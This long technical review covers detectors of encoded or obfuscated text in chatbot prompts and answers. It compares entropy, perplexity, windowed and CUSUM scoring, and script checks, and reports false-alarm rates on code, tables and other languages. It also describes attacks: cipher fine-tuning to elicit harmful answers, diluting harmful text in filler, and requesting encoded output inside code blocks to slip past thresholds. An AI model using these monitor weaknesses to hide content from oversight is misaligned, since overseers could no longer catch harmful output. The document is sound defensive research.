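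Confidence scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that labels given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Kargaran and colleagues rejected one identifier, Franc, partly because it usually gives its top language a score of 1.0 and several others nearly as much. In the "calibrated" version of UniLID, the word refers to correcting the scores of poorly estimated languages, and Meister and colleagues didn't measure whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Good calibration on ordinary text doesn't guarantee meaningful scores on ciphertext, which has no right label.

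OpenLID-v3, a language identifier from Fedorova and colleagues, has labels for 194 languages and one for "not a language", which it learned from random character sequences and non-linguistic noise found on the web. Of the options here, this is the closest to a label for encoded text. But OpenLID-v3 also often gave this label wrongly to colloquial run-on sentences with little punctuation in transcripts of parliamentary debates in Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia.

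Another option is to accept a label only if two identifiers agree on it. On web text in easily confused languages, requiring OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID to agree gave fewer wrong labels than either identifier alone and found 87.8% of the texts, compared with 91.0% for GlotLID alone. However, the two identifiers never agreed on a small set of Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian Twitter users, so a detector that treated disagreement as a sign of encoding would have flagged every user.

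### Unicode script checks

Some altered text is easier to catch by looking at its characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also records which script each letter belongs to. A script check ignores digits and punctuation and flags any word whose letters come from more than one script, such as "pаssword" written with a Cyrillic "а".

A mixed-script check needs exceptions because Japanese routinely mixes three scripts and scientific writing has terms such as "β-carotene". It also misses words made entirely of look-alikes, such as "cocoa" spelled with five Cyrillic letters. To catch these, a detector has to check whether a lone Cyrillic word in an English sentence consists only of letters that look like Latin ones, which is rarely true of a genuine Russian quotation.

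Invisible characters need similar care because they have legitimate uses. The soft hyphen marks where a word may break at the end of a line, and German web pages containing soft hyphens filled the Zhuang collection of Caswell and colleagues. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep some letters from joining, and another invisible character joins the symbols that make up many emoji. An invisible character after every letter of an English word serves no such purpose.

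A rare script doesn't prove that the text is in the language that normally uses it. Some Cherokee letters resemble Latin ones, and people use them to make English look decorative. As a result, only 16% of the supposed Cherokee text was Cherokee. The neural identifier couldn't discard the decorative English, but filtering with the word list raised the share of real Cherokee to 95%.

Script checks don't detect Base64, hexadecimal, a Caesar shift or reversed English, because these all use ordinary Latin letters and digits. Software can often repair the text that script checks do detect. Unicode defines a standard conversion that turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, but it leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged, so look-alike letters need a separate table.

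## Scanning in windows, combining signals and training a detector

Entropy, characters per token and perplexity are all averages, so a short encoded passage in a long answer can go unnoticed. Scoring short runs of tokens, called windows, makes the passage stand out, but each additional window is another chance for a false alarm.

### Dilution

Suppose an answer has 200 fluent tokens with an average surprise of 2 nats and 20 encoded tokens with an average of 8. That is 200 × 2 + 20 × 8 = 560 nats over 220 tokens, or 2.55 per token, which gives a perplexity of about 12.7, compared with 7.4 for the fluent part alone. Ordinary answers differ from each other by more than that, so a threshold low enough to catch this answer would also flag many harmless ones. A 20-token window covering exactly the encoded passage has a perplexity of about 3,000.

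With these numbers, the average surprise is 2 + 6f, where f is the share of the answer's tokens that are encoded. If the same passage appears among 2,000 fluent tokens, f falls to about 1% and the perplexity is 7.8.

Filters that judge harm have the same weakness. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) hid short harmful texts in filler from Wikipedia and ran the result through 15 filters. On average, the filters caught 76% of the harmful texts at a total length of about 250 words, and 25% at about 32,000 words. To test length alone, the study also filled long texts with copies of the harmful passage. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%, so dilution explains most of the loss. The tests covered both prompts and model answers. On answers, the filters caught 83.5% when the harmful part made up at least half of the text and 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%. Judging the text in chunks, with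 settings that depended on its length, improved the average result of six filters by 22%.

### Placing the windows

A window helps only if most of it falls on the encoded passage. If 20-token windows follow one another without overlap, the 20 encoded tokens can be split evenly between two windows. Each window then averages 5 nats, for a perplexity of about 150. Starting a new window every 10 tokens guarantees that one of them holds at least 15 encoded tokens, which gives it a perplexity of at least about 665. Starting one at every token guarantees that one window matches the passage exactly. This takes little extra compute, since a program can keep a running total by adding the newest token's value and subtracting the oldest's.

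A window can be too long or too short. A 100-token window over the same passage has a perplexity of only about 25, while a single rare name can dominate the five-token windows that Zychlinski and Kainan suggested for characters per token. The best length also seems to depend on the reference model. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) looked for attack strings in prompts with windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens. The best length was 1, 10 or 15 tokens, depending on which of six models scored the prompts, and 20 consistently did worse. Shi and colleagues had found that 20 worked best on emails.

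*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* reports the one windowed result on model answers. The ten-token filter missed only 4% of answers that ended in a phrase found by searching a vocabulary word by word, but it missed 66% to 93% of answers manipulated in fluent English, for example by adding a claim that most people rated the answer highly. The filter would probably catch Base64 as well, since Base64 also puts a run of unlikely tokens in an otherwise normal answer.

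### False alarms across many windows

Every window is another chance to misfire. If each window has a false-alarm rate α and the windows are independent, the chance that an ordinary answer with m windows sets off at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − α)^m

With α = 0.1%, a long answer of 10,000 tokens has 500 separate 20-token windows and a 39% chance of a false alarm. An answer of 1,000 tokens has 50 windows and a 4.9% chance. Testing many windows is probably part of the reason the ten-token filter of Jain and colleagues flagged more everyday instructions than their whole-prompt version did.

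Windows in real text are not independent. An answer with one odd-looking line of code usually has several, so the alarms are concentrated in fewer answers and the share of answers flagged is lower than the formula gives. Whatever the dependence, that share in the 500-window example is between 0.1%, if every flagged answer has an alarm in all its windows, and 50%, if no answer has more than one alarm.

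Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into both dilution and repeated chances at Google DeepMind. They were building activation probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally for each token (its activations). These probes looked for requests for help with cyberattacks, in prompts only. The team trained the probes and chose their thresholds on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones, with harmless examples averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The probes differed mainly in how they turned per-token scores into one verdict:

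| How the probe combines its scores | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest-scoring ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The 82% is the worst case for single tokens, and a smaller version of the same probe flagged 7.8%. Even so, the window gave the best compromise here, and the same arithmetic applies to a detector of encoded text.

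### Keeping the false alarms down

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the false-alarm rate for a 500-window answer at 0.1%, each window can raise a false alarm only once in 500,000 times. Estimating such a strict threshold takes millions of ordinary windows, and the threshold misses milder encodings. An easier method is to take a large set of ordinary answers, record the highest window score in each, and set the threshold so that 99.9% of those maximums fall below it. This method doesn't assume that windows are independent, but the engineer has to set separate thresholds for short and long answers, because longer answers tend to have higher maximums.

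Another remedy is to raise an alarm only after two consecutive flagged windows. With non-overlapping windows, this would cut the chance of a false alarm in the example from 39% to about 0.05% if the windows were independent, but that is too optimistic. If a flagged window in ordinary text has a 20% chance of being followed by another, the chance of a false alarm falls only to about 10%. The rule can also miss short encoded passages, because a run must be at least 59 tokens long to be certain of filling two whole 20-token windows wherever it starts.

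Sequential tests do away with fixed windows. The best-known one is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t − k)

and raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Here Z_t measures how far token t is above the normal level, in units of the normal spread, and k is a small allowance that pulls the total back towards zero. Say that the normal surprise is 2 nats with a spread of 2, and choose k = 1 and h = 20. A typical fluent token adds −1, so the total stays at or near zero. An encoded token with a surprise of 8 nats adds 2, and the alarm comes after ten of them. A rare name with a surprise of 14 nats adds 5, which disappears again over the next five ordinary tokens. Binary and Morse score unusually low, so they need a second total with the sign of Z reversed.

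Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied this test to next-token entropy, which measures how unsure the model is before it sees each token. They took the normal level from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a company puts before every conversation. Their test set had 1,012 prompts with attack strings and 1,012 harmless prompts with similar perplexities. Across six models, the test's F1 was between 0.77 and 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windows. Keeping a running total mattered more than the choice of signal. With plain surprise on one model, the running total had an F1 of 0.87 and the best window had 0.74.

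Those figures don't show the high false-alarm rate. With the same model, 20.5% of the prompts that the entropy version flagged were harmless, and it flagged roughly one in five of all the harmless prompts. The rate should be lower on everyday traffic, because the researchers chose difficult harmless prompts and set the threshold to maximise F1. They also point out that the theory behind the test assumes independent observations, which tokens are not. An engineer therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary answers rather than derive it from the theory.

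A detector can also use separate thresholds for prose and code. Models usually put code between lines of three backticks, so a program can find these blocks, score them against ordinary code and apply a stricter threshold to everything else. However, a user can get around the stricter threshold by asking for the encoded text inside a code block. Checking that the block contains the keywords and brackets of a real programming language catches some of these cases, but a valid program can consist of little more than one long string that holds the encoded text.

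### Answers that appear as the model writes them

Chatbots often show an answer while the model is still producing it. Lenin and colleagues note that a verdict at the end may come after the user has seen the text, and that holding back the whole answer loses the speed of streaming. A streaming detector has to judge unfinished text repeatedly. Some do so at every token, like the streaming version described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares such filters by counting an answer as unsafe if the filter triggers at any time.

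This brings back the problem of repeated chances even for a score that covers the whole answer. After three tokens, an average perplexity is little more than noise, and one early spike is enough for an alarm that later text can't cancel. A detector can set a minimum length or smooth its scores. Cunningham and colleagues average a probe's scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one stray token doesn't flag an answer. In use they switch to a running average,

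A_t = αs_t + (1 − α)A_{t−1}

where s_t is the newest score. This needs only one stored number instead of the last 16 scores.

Filters that judge meaning also struggle with unfinished text, because a harmless explanation and a dangerous one can start the same way. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes both blocked harmless answers and missed attacks to the missing later text. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a filter trained to estimate how harmful the likely continuations are. Encoded text is easier to recognize early, since Base64 looks like Base64 from the first few tokens, but the detector doesn't yet know how long the string will be. SHA-256, a common checksum, is 64 hexadecimal digits long, so a detector that waits for a 65th digit doesn't flag it.

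If the detector waits for more tokens before deciding, the user sees some of the output in the meantime. In a Caesar shift, where the King passage averaged 2.1 characters per token, 20 tokens show about 42 characters, or seven or eight words. Anyone who knows the scheme can read those words without the rest, and a program that receives the answer piece by piece keeps what it already has even if a chat window deletes its copy. A small buffer avoids this. If the application always shows text 20 tokens behind the model, and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the user waits an extra 0.4 seconds at the start and notices no delay after that. *SentGuard* uses such a buffer and releases only sentences it has checked. For encoded text, the buffer would also need a maximum length, because a Base64 string has no full stops.

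### Combining scores

According to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), Alon and Kamfonas measured both the perplexity and the length of each prompt, because perplexity alone could flag too many ordinary prompts. They gave both numbers to boosted trees, a classifier made of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

How a detector combines signals matters as much as which signals it uses. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a prompt-screening tool, describes a score that divides a prompt's length by its perplexity. Flagging prompts that score above 89.79 caught 31% of the attacks in NVIDIA's data, with a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. The score is highest for long, fluent prompts, such as an elaborate role-play. It would be lower for most encoded text than for ordinary text of the same length, because encoded text usually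 has higher perplexity. A prompt of length 1,000 scores 100 if its perplexity is 10, but only 5 if its perplexity is 200.

The same tool has a second check, which flags a prompt if the perplexity of its beginning or end is above 1,845.65. It caught 49 of 50 attack strings with a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. The threshold was the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 strings, so 49 detections were guaranteed. The low false-alarm rate is more informative. Checking only two windows leaves few chances for false alarms, but it would miss an encoded passage in the middle of a text. The check also skips texts of 20 words or fewer, and because it splits words at spaces, it counts a Base64 string of any length as one word. NVIDIA warns that both checks raise many more false alarms on code and on languages other than English.

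Perplexity and characters per token combine more naturally. Dividing the average surprise per token by the characters per token gives the surprise per character. This separates the two versions of the King passage even if both have a perplexity of 30, since the English has 0.71 nats per character and the Caesar shift has 1.63. However, binary with equally likely digits has 0.69, almost the same as the English. The ratio discards information that the two numbers had separately. The share of characters that are 0 or 1 would distinguish the binary from the English.

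A trained classifier can use all of these scores. Logistic regression multiplies each score by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability. As any one score rises, the probability can only rise or only fall, so the model can't flag both very low and very high perplexity unless an engineer adds a suitable input, such as perplexity's distance from its normal value. Boosted trees can learn both thresholds without that input, but they can also overfit more easily.

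Adding more signals helps less than their number suggests, because most of them react to the same features of a text. If n signals are equally good and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent signals. Five signals with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5. Suppose each one separates encoded from ordinary text by two standard deviations and the scores follow a normal curve. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, one signal catches 14% of the encoded texts, five independent ones catch 92%, and five with a correlation of 0.6 catch 25%. Entropy, letter pairs, characters per token and perplexity are likely to be closely related in this way, since a line of compressed code disturbs all four. A word-list check or the user's request probably adds more than a fifth character statistic would.

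Cunningham and colleagues saw the same effect when detecting harm. Their probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other, and averaging the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers. They chose the weights on the test data, which somewhat inflates the results for all the combinations.

Detectors can also work in sequence. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the two together refused 0.05% of queries in a month of real use. *PGuard* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. The first stage can raise many false alarms because a flag only leads to another check, so character statistics suit this stage. However, anything the first stage misses never reaches the second.

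### Gibberish classifiers

Several companies offer ready-made detectors of "gibberish" for chatbots. One openly available model is *autonlp-Gibberish-Detector-492513457*, by the developer madhurjindal. Its description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Even the separate words mean nothing | dfdfer fgerfow2e0d qsqskdsd djksdnfkff swq |
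| Word salad | Real words that make no sense together | 22 madhur old punjab pickle chennai |
| Mild gibberish | Errors that spoil the meaning of a sentence | Madhur study in a teacher |
| Clean | A complete, meaningful sentence | I love this website |

The model would probably classify ciphertext as noise. It covers only English and classified 97.4% of its validation texts correctly. That figure treats confusing mild gibberish with clean text the same as missing a string of noise, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for either mild gibberish or noise. The model's description reports no tests on Base64, code or tables.

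Guardrails AI's *Gibberish Text* checks model outputs. By default it scores each sentence separately with a threshold of 0.5, so a long answer gives it many chances to flag normal text by mistake. In the company's example, it rejects "Floppyland love great coffee okay" and "Fox fox fox" but accepts "Move to New York City". Protect AI's *Preventing LLM Meltdowns with LLM Guard* introduces a similar scanner, which the company added after a bug made ChatGPT produce nonsense. Neither company gives error rates on these pages. Both products are meant to catch incoherent answers, but a correctly enciphered answer is coherent and takes a form that the classifier never learned.

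An engineer could train a classifier to detect encoded text directly. Training data is easy to make because a program can encode any part of an ordinary answer and record exactly which tokens it changed, whereas data for a harm filter needs someone or something to mark where the harm begins. The classifier may learn the marks of particular schemes, such as the dGhl that often starts a Base64 text beginning with "the", so a fair test must use schemes that were absent from training.

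A language model with suitable instructions can also detect obfuscation. OpenAI documents a jailbreak check that asks a model to look for several kinds of manipulation, including obfuscation that disguises harmful intent. The example uses GPT-4.1 mini with a confidence threshold of 0.7.

### The CIFR benchmark

The most careful test on unseen schemes is in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025). The paper studies fine-tuning services, which let customers train a company's model further on their own examples. An attacker can use such a service to teach a model a cipher and then ask harmful questions in it. The paper introduces the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) to test which defences detect these attacks.

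They made many copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Some had harmless extra training in general conversation, protein science or imitating another model's answers, and seven had learned a cipher. The ciphers used character codes, substituted letters or messages hidden in lines of ordinary verse. Two stronger ciphers were dropped because the model couldn't write harmful answers in them.

Their own defence was a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations at the last token of a text, taken from one middle layer, and converts it into a probability of harm. They trained a single probe on activations from several harmless copies and four of the cipher copies. The tests used different prompts and three further ciphers, one from a family missing from the training data. They compared the probe with OpenAI's moderation filter, a Claude Sonnet model from 2024 with instructions to watch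 for ciphers, and the fine-tuned model itself with similar instructions. The table gives the share of harmful encoded prompts that each one caught:

| Cipher family | In the probe's training? | Moderation filter | Claude | Fine-tuned model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character codes | Yes | 0% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Letter substitution, two variants | Yes | 0% | 100% | 99.7–99.8% | 100% |
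| Letter substitution, new variant | No | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Hidden in verse | Yes | 0% | 45.8% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Hidden in verse, new variant | No | 0.2% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| New substitution family | No | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The paper's average accuracy is over 99% across all seven ciphers and 98.5% across the three unseen ones. The probe's advantage is in detecting the verse, a fluent form of concealment. To answer questions written in a cipher, a model has to work out what they mean, and the probe can use that processing. The similar classifier that Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained on content filters didn't work on ciphers, probably because those filters couldn't decode them.

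When trained on plain text alone, the probe was poor at detecting harm in unseen ciphers. Adding one cipher family to its training data improved it greatly. Youstra and colleagues also removed the direction in the activations that the probe relied on and trained a new probe on what remained. After a hundred rounds of this, accuracy was still nearly perfect, so information about harm is spread widely through the model.

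On the harmless copies, the probe classified 99.6% to 100% of the test prompts correctly. Those test sets seem to mix ordinary prompts with harmful ones in plain English, so these figures don't give the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, which could be somewhat above 0.4%. The researchers describe the probe's false-alarm rates only as "low to moderate".

The probe detects harmful content, encoded or not, rather than encoding itself. It needs the activations of the model processing the text, so a company can't run it on text alone. Every encoded prompt in the test was harmful, so the results don't show how the probe would treat a harmless one, such as a teacher's cipher puzzle. The lack of harmless encoded prompts also makes Claude's perfect scores on substituted letters hard to interpret. Claude was told to answer "unsafe" whenever it was in doubt, and a monitor that rejected everything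 unreadable would have scored just as well. Youstra and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the probe and tried to get around it.

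## How often the signals misfire on code, tables and multilingual text

Most of the false-alarm rates so far come from English instructions and emails. Model answers also contain program code, tables and text in many languages, and these can score like encoded text. The evidence on them comes mostly from studies of source files, web pages and translated sentences. None of these studies ran a detector of encoded text on model answers, so their figures only suggest how often one would misfire.

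Some harmless strings are unlike ordinary language. The version-control program Git labels each saved change with a commit ID, usually 40 hexadecimal digits, and a web page can contain an icon encoded in Base64. A detector that flags these strings has measured them correctly, but for someone who asked for a working web page, the effect is the same as a false alarm.

### Hashes, keys and embedded data

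Scanners for leaked passwords and keys have run entropy rules on real code for years. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compared nine of these scanners on 818 public code repositories, where earlier researchers had labelled 97,479 suspicious strings by hand as real secrets or harmless.

Among nine secret scanners, precision ranged from 75% for GitHub's to below 1%, and five were under 7%. TruffleHog, run with its entropy check on, raised 90,982 alerts, of which 6% were real secrets. GitHub's scanner raised 1,721 alerts but found only 36% of the distinct secrets.

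Real code contains many strings that look random but hide nothing. About two thirds of the labelled strings were random strings and identifiers such as commit IDs, and more than 99% of those were harmless.

The researchers also inspected 50 false alarms from each scanner. Many came from broad patterns, such as a rule that treats anything ending in "key" as a secret and so flags "testkey". A detector of encoded text wouldn't make that mistake because it has no such patterns. Others came from entropy checks, which flagged commit IDs and dummy strings such as "ThisIsAReallyLongString". That string has an entropy of about 4.1 bits per character, about the same as a random-looking string of 47 letters and digits. A random commit ID averages about 3.7 bits per character, so an entropy cutoff of 3.5 would flag nearly all commit IDs.

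Precision depends on how many secrets the code contains, so these percentages don't carry over to model answers. The number of alarms per line carries over better. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) ran three scanners over 292,527 lines from four open-source projects, most of them in Python. One of the scanners and one of the projects were Mishra's own.

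| Scanner | Findings | Per 1,000 lines | Findings in the three outside projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra's scanner | 10 | 0.034 | 10 |
| Gitleaks | 61 | 0.208 | 12 |
| TruffleHog | 68 | 0.233 | 27 |

The last column is the fairer comparison. Mishra's project contains fake credentials as test data, and Mishra's scanner has rules for skipping them.

All ten findings from Mishra's scanner were false alarms. Six were copies of the same template address in documentation, and three were passwords in worked examples. Only one came from the entropy rule, which flagged a constant listing the 66 characters a web address can contain without escaping. Each character occurs once, so the constant has an entropy of 6 bits, the highest possible for its length.

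At one entropy alarm in 292,527 lines, the rule would flag about one in 6,000 answers with 50 lines of code each. But Mishra's entropy rule applies only to strings that none of the scanner's 43 named rules match, and the source code of established libraries contains few random strings. On 700 harmless, made-up test strings, the same scanner raised 17 false alarms (2.4%) and the other two raised none. Mishra attributes the difference to the many bare Base64 values in that test set. A detector of encoded text has to react to Base64, so its false-alarm rate on code that contains such values would probably be closer to 2.4%.

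Minified JavaScript, which is compressed to load faster, is harder still. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, tested nine scanners on the JavaScript that 113 web applications at one organisation send to browsers. One of them, SecretFinder, found 63 real credentials and raised 1,402 false alarms, or about 12 per application. It matches strings by format, looking for 32 hexadecimal digits, text that looks like Base64, and UUIDs (standard random identifiers). The same formats occur in the hashes that build tools put into file names and in the names of internal page elements. A detector that looks for long strings of Base64 or hexadecimal characters would have much the same problem.

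TruffleHog raised only 8 false alarms on the same code while finding 71 credentials, so a high false-alarm rate isn't inevitable. Gorijala's scanner found 151 and raised 24 false alarms. It accepts a high-entropy string only if a name beside it, such as "apiKey", suggests a credential. A detector of encoded text can't use this rule, because a hidden message need not have such a name beside it. Gorijala describes entropy alone as noisy on minified code but gives no separate count for that code.

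### Readable code

Code without random strings is less of a problem, although it comes close to the thresholds for characters per token. *LoPace* (2026), a paper on compressing prompts, reports 2.8 to 3.5 characters per token for prompts that are mostly code, using GPT-4's tokenizer. Zychlinski and Kainan chose thresholds from 2.69 to 2.92 for four tokenizers, so most of the range for code passes, but by a smaller margin than prose.

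Some code is less likely to fall below a threshold. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) found that Python from a widely used software library scored about as high as essays on most of the ten tokenizers tested, probably because library code has long descriptive names and many comments. Short scripts with one-letter variables and a lot of punctuation should score lower. Neither paper gives the share of code samples that fall below a threshold.

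Perplexity on code can also mislead in an unexpected direction. Shi and colleagues warned that code naturally has high perplexity. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, found the opposite on average. They scored 80 language models on 14 kinds of newly published text, with 500 samples of each kind, so that the models were unlikely to have memorised the samples. Their measure is the compression rate, which is a model's average surprise per byte as a percentage of the 8 bits that a byte takes up. Lower rates mean more predictable text. Four of the models scored as follows:

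| Reference model | Parameters | English fiction | English encyclopedia | Non-English encyclopedia | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 9.17% | 6.98% | 6.09% | 3.16% | 3.70% |
| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | 9.60% | 7.71% | 9.24% | 4.09% | 4.85% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 10.54% | 8.14% | 7.79% | 4.22% | 4.94% |
| Falcon-H1 | 0.5 billion | 12.96% | 10.53% | 18.95% | 6.20% | 7.27% |

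For Gemma 4, C++ was about half as surprising per byte as an English encyclopedia article. Perplexity also depends on token length. If tokens average four bytes in the encyclopedia and 3.2 in C++, these rates correspond to perplexities of about 5 and 1.8, respectively. A lower limit set to catch binary with a perplexity of 2 would then also flag ordinary C++.

The warning by Shi and colleagues still applies to short windows. A random commit ID contains 160 bits that no model can predict. If it takes 20 to 25 tokens, its perplexity is roughly 80 to 250, in a program that otherwise scores near 2. A detector that sets a maximum perplexity for each window and a minimum for the whole answer could flag the same harmless program for breaking both limits.

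### Tables, logs and notation

Roberts and colleagues also ran their ten tokenizers on digits of pi, random identifiers, tables from financial reports, and emoji. With most tokenizers, emoji had the fewest characters per token, nearly ten times fewer than essays and code. The results for digits and emoji differed by about 100% between the two tokenizers furthest apart.

The scores for digits, identifiers and emoji varied little from sample to sample, while those for prose and code varied more. If a tokenizer's average score for a kind of text is well below the threshold, the detector will flag nearly every long passage of it. The false-alarm rate for text with consistent scores is likely to be close to either 0 or 100%, which an average over all ordinary answers would hide.

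Perplexity on tables depends on the tokenizer too. Suppose a table contains three-digit numbers separated by spaces, and a reference model can predict the spaces but not the numbers. Each number has a surprisal of ln 900 = 6.8 nats. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses two tokens for a number and its space, for an average of 3.4 nats per token and a perplexity of 30. Qwen's tokenizer uses four, for an average of 1.7 nats per token and a perplexity of about 5.5. The table might be within a detector's limits with one tokenizer and outside them with the other.

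Logs and specialist notation trigger different signals. The ordinary sentence "the meeting starts at noon" has an entropy of 3.35 bits per character.

| Text | Example | Entropy | What could flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time stamp in a log | 2026-12-05T14:03:27Z | 3.38 | Characters per token (about 1.5 with GPT-4o's tokenizer) |
| Chess opening | 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 | 3.52 | Characters per token (at most 1.45 with GPT-4o's tokenizer) |
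| Aspirin as a chemical string | CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O | 2.33 | A lower limit on entropy |
| Part of the protein insulin | GIVEQCCTSICSLYQLENYCN | 3.34 | Letter frequencies |

The time stamp and the chess moves score low on characters per token because GPT-4o's tokenizer never puts a letter and a digit in the same token. The aspirin string has only six different characters. Its entropy is below 2.65, the value for the meeting sentence with spaces between its letters, so a lower limit that catches spaced-out English also flags aspirin. Each letter in the insulin fragment stands for an amino acid. Only 9 of its 21 letters are among the ten most common in English, so Friedman's test with a limit of ten would flag it.

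These examples are single strings, so they don't give a misfire rate. A line of chess moves in a paragraph of explanation would barely change the paragraph's average, but a user who asks for the record of a whole game or the full sequence of a protein gets a long run of such text. None of the studies described here tested a detector on logs, chess notation, chemical strings or protein sequences.

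### Languages other than English

Tokenizers use more tokens for the same content in most other languages than in English, which lowers characters per token. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counts tokens for 2,009 English sentences and their professional translations into the languages of India, using nine tokenizers. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) does the same for 997 sentences from the same collection, using ten tokenizers and languages from around the world. Both report the ratio of tokens in the translation to tokens in the English original.

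A language's characters per token can be estimated from that ratio:

characters per token ≈ (English characters per token × length ratio) / token ratio

The length ratio is the translation's length in characters divided by the original's. The last column of the table assumes this ratio is 1. The King passage had 4.8 characters per token in English, so under that assumption a translation falls below the GPT-4o threshold of 2.92 characters per token when its token ratio is above 4.8 / 2.92, or about 1.64.

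| Language | Script | Token ratio, GPT-4 | Token ratio, GPT-4o | Counted by | Estimated characters per token, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | Latin | 2.47 | 1.50 | Churchill and Skiena | 3.2 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 4.78 | 1.57 | Arimbur and colleagues | 3.1 |
| Mizo | Latin | 1.96 | 1.81 | Arimbur and colleagues | 2.7 |
| Tamil | Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | Arimbur and colleagues | 2.4 |
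| Odia | Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | Arimbur and colleagues | 1.0 |
| Shan | Myanmar | 15.33 | 8.10 | Churchill and Skiena | 0.6 |
| Santali | Ol Chiki | 12.76 | 13.72 | Arimbur and colleagues | 0.3 |

The estimates are rough, but the one for Hindi can be checked. The formula gives 1.0 characters per token with GPT-4's tokenizer, and Arimbur and colleagues report about one for Hindi's script with the same tokenizer. Chinese is an exception to the equal-length assumption because its translations have far fewer characters than the English text. It therefore averages only about one character per token with GPT-4o, even though it needs just 1.26 times as many tokens as English.

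Newer tokenizers have helped some languages much more than others. The ratio for Hindi fell by two thirds from GPT-4's tokenizer to GPT-4o's, which would lift typical Hindi answers just above the threshold, while the ratio for Santali rose slightly.

Zychlinski and Kainan's second tokenizer exempts text in non-Latin scripts, so it would stop the false alarms on Odia, Shan and Santali. The exemption doesn't cover Mizo, a language of north-eastern India that uses the Latin alphabet and has little text on the web. Mizo took about 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English with every tokenizer that Arimbur and colleagues tested.

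Text in languages such as Marathi can have a similar problem when it is typed in Latin letters. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Marathi social media posts typed this way took 2.14 tokens per word, and English posts took 1.36. If a word and its space take six characters on average, the Marathi posts have about 2.8 characters per token, just below the threshold, and the English posts have about 4.4. Hindi posts in Latin letters, often mixed with English, took 1.61 tokens per word in one collection and would stay above the threshold.

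For perplexity, the languages in the reference model's training data seem to matter more than its size. In Tan and colleagues' results, OLMo 3 predicted English encyclopedia articles better than the much smaller Gemma 3, but non-English ones worse. The rates measure surprise per byte, and a Hindi or Chinese character takes three bytes, so the non-English rates are best compared between models, not with the English rates. The small Falcon model's rate was one and a half times Gemma 4's on English articles and three times Gemma 4's on non-English ones. A perplexity limit tuned on English answers with a small model like Falcon would therefore produce many more false alarms in other languages. Tan and colleagues give one average for all non-English articles, so their results don't show which languages would have the most false alarms.

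Language identifiers make many errors on rare languages, and code confuses them further. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of the security of model-written code, examined 82,843 chatbot conversations that contained code. The dataset labeled 48,391 of them as English, but the researchers found English queries in only 34,478. Many of the mislabeled conversations contained a lot of short code snippets. A detector that expects an answer in the user's language could flag an ordinary Russian explanation if the code in it made the identifier label it as English.

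### Whose answers a filter would flag

Code and languages other than English make up a large share of chatbot use. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) found code in the model's replies in 587,568 (18.4%) of 3.2 million conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. In an earlier WildChat release of about a million conversations, described in *WildChat* (2024), 53% of the turns were in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. *ShareChat* (2025) covers 142,808 conversations in 95 languages from five chatbot platforms, with 61.8% of the conversations in English and 18.0% in Japanese.

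A threshold on characters per token that isn't corrected for script would flag almost every Chinese answer, and these make up about one turn in eight in WildChat. It would probably flag Japanese answers about as often, since Japanese also packs a lot of meaning into few characters. After correcting for script, most of the remaining false alarms would probably come from programmers, because there are so many of them.

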